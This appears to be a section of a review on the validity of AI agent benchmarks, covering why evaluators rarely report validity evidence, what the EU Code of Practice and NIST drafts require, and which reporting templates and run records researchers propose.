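| Latent ability | Attempted: Ge and colleagues | Attempted: Ge and colleagues | Attempted: *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* | Attempted: Kirgis and colleagues | Absent: Ge and colleagues |
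| Generalisability theory | Attempted: Hardy and colleagues | Done: Hardy and colleagues | Absent: Hardy and colleagues | Absent: Hardy and colleagues | Absent: Hardy and colleagues |
| Conditions on the environment | Attempted: Zhu and colleagues | Attempted: Zhang and colleagues | Absent: Shao and colleagues | Done: Zhu and colleagues | Absent: Shao and colleagues |
| Models of combined error | Attempted: Caban | Absent: Caban | Absent: Caban | Attempted: Gurram | Attempted: Seshadri and colleagues |

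Some of these marks are judgement calls. Hardy and colleagues compared their ranking with other agent benchmarks. This is convergent evidence, so they get "attempted" for the construct, but they get "absent" for prediction because those benchmarks are also tests. Uuk and colleagues get "attempted" for prediction because they rated how well results would hold outside the test, though they left out criterion evidence. Seshadri and colleagues replaced simulated users with real people, which brings the test closer to real use but does not measure an outcome at work.

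An "absent" rating matters little if another method serves the same purpose. Evaluators can find a broken grader with Zhu and colleagues' checklist, without generalisability theory. They also have a sound method for separating a model's performance from its scaffold's, although most benchmarks include too few scaffolds for precise estimates. A lack of theory therefore doesn't explain why some evaluators report nothing about either issue.

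Current theory does not adequately account for steps that depend on earlier ones. The one attempt to do so can detect dependence within a run, but it does not model how an early mistake changes what the agent faces later. Fixed checkpoints avoid this problem only by removing some of the consequences of early mistakes.

Prediction has few entries, although psychologists have compared test scores with later outcomes for generations and their method needs little adaptation for agents. METR's comparison of automated test results with maintainers' decisions, the closest example so far, needed none of the five approaches. Most of what the audits looked for is simpler still: coefficients, version numbers, costs and counts of failures. Validity evidence is therefore scarce mainly because evaluators don't collect or report it, rather than because they lack methods, except for long runs whose steps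 depend on one another.

### Why evaluators don't collect the evidence

Cost probably explains some of the missing studies. Chen and colleagues report that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on the benchmark ExploitBench, not counting engineering work. At such prices, few groups can afford to repeat every run in several scaffolds. Tabassi and colleagues write that costs limit who can evaluate agents, and that grants alone are unlikely to sustain independent evaluators.

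But cost cannot explain why papers omit evidence that takes little extra work to report. Five papers in Caban's survey reported the percentage of cases on which raters agreed but did not correct it for chance, though the correction needs only the existing ratings and a few lines of arithmetic. Writing down a benchmark's version takes even less work.

Some studies also have too few agents or long tasks. A proper test of whether step scores improve predictions would need about 48 agents, and METR's suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Researchers could pool results to get more agents, but the public records make this hard. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, and most records lack the settings needed to tell whether two results are comparable.

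Scaffolds change so quickly that validity evidence can soon go out of date. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The two reports used different scaffolds, and the label on the official scaffold had since come to refer to another version. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which score to cite. Such rapid change is a reason to expect few long validity studies, since the system may be obsolete before the study ends. It is also a reason for evaluators to record the exact scaffold, which they often fail to do.

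Outside evaluators sometimes cannot see what an agent did. According to Chen and colleagues, leading AI companies now release summaries of their models' reasoning in place of the raw text. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tested an automated auditor on eight benchmarks. The auditor flagged 8.5% more tasks with major flaws when it could read records of agents' runs (trajectories) than when it saw only the benchmark's own materials. For many tasks the result was the same either way, so outsiders can find many faults without trajectories. Only one of the eight agent papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit gave a full breakdown of failures, and a lack of access does not explain this, because the papers' authors had run the agents themselves.

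AI evaluators have had little contact with psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, which explains some of the omissions that would be easy to fix. Caban describes a paper on hate speech that argues against using Cohen's kappa for subjective labels and then uses it. Meimandi and colleagues found that only 18% of human-centred measures and 12% of economic ones used a validated instrument. But this explanation is becoming less convincing, because AI evaluation and psychometrics now overlap. Anka Reuel, for example, co-wrote both Salaudeen and colleagues' validity framework and *Evaluation Cards*, and was a vice-chair of one of the groups behind the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

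Incentives are harder to measure. A benchmark's developers gain users and citations if people trust it, and they may gain little from announcing that its scores are wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* offers a small test of how open developers are to criticism. In September 2026 its authors sent their findings and proposed repairs to three of the four benchmark teams they had examined. They could not send them to the fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, which had closed its public channel for reporting faults and had a policy of declining outside reports. That policy may reflect limited staff time as much as a wish to avoid bad news.

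AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they report their own scores. Where both a company and an outside party had reported a result, Reuel and colleagues found that 0.0% of the company reports and 16.6% of the outside ones gave the basic settings. The way the database collects reports could explain some of this difference. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. More independent testing would therefore expose many disagreements, though some would come from legitimate differences in settings.

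There is also evidence against deliberate concealment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions of details that nobody had required. OpenAI published audits that undermined a benchmark it had helped to create and another it had recommended. Cost and small samples probably explain most of the missing large studies. When the missing evidence is easy to produce, the best explanation may be that reviewers, leaderboard operators and customers rarely ask for it.

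### What official documents ask for

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to ask for validity evidence. Appendix 3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a report by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity here means that a result is sound within the test.

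That list doesn't include construct validity, although an evaluator could hardly defend a claim about dangerous capabilities without saying what the test measures. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, sets out practices for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation, that may help evaluators achieve the three listed properties.

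The Code also affects the choice of scaffold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2, which requires companies to bring out a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, such as changes to scaffolding and tools. Those methods must match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects people to use it. A company therefore can't support a claim about what attackers could do by testing the model only in a weak scaffold.

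The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules only on 2 August 2026. The external validity requirement will be hardest to meet for the most dangerous abilities. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Companies have to rely on specialised tests for these abilities, but Uuk and colleagues did not rate external validity as "reasonable" in any of the 19 studies they reviewed.

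The International Network, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, gives more detailed advice on constructs. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, state what they leave out, justify their tasks and scoring, and compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Its document does not cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist and NIST guidance.

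In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on testing language models and agent systems in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST acknowledged in the announcement that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge." In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers responded with findings on how reliably agents behave.

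NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST released a second draft in August 2026, with comments due by 6 October. The framework covers agents along with many other kinds of AI, and it links the data from each test to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. An airline could use it to plan a test of customer service, but the airline would still have to supply evidence that its chosen tests measure good service.

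### What reporting templates would add

A template makes missing validity evidence visible. Reuel and colleagues derived one from 52 papers on evaluation practice and tested it in interviews with practitioners. Its five parts cover design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. The design part includes goals, constructs and validity evidence, and the preparation part includes checks on scoring and on leaked test material.

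The template also records where each score comes from, including the benchmark, the subset of tasks and the metric. For example, separate entries for τ-bench's airline and retail tasks would make it easy to see that Caban's estimates mix the two.

Reuel and colleagues' online tool automatically checks reproducibility, completeness, the source of each result and the comparability of scores, but not the quality of the validity evidence. Evaluators may also leave fields blank, which makes the template easier to adopt but lets them skip the hardest questions.

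Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a narrower record that software writes at the end of each run. It lists the scaffold version, environment, model settings, cost and types of failure. They have written additions of about 30 lines each for two existing agent tools. This information suits automation because a program could have saved most of the details missing from the papers they audited. A leaderboard could require the record with every submission without running any models itself.

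Caban would add a required field for agreement between graders, stating the measure used, why it was chosen and the minimum acceptable value. Reporting agreement could reveal an unclear construct as well as a poor grader. In a study that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses about mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). More raters would not fix that, because the experts did not share a standard for a good response.

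Disclosure alone will not reveal every fault. An evaluator could complete Moghadasi and Ghaderi's record for every run of the τ-bench airline test without discovering the test's faulty tasks. But the failure counts might prompt someone to read the runs.
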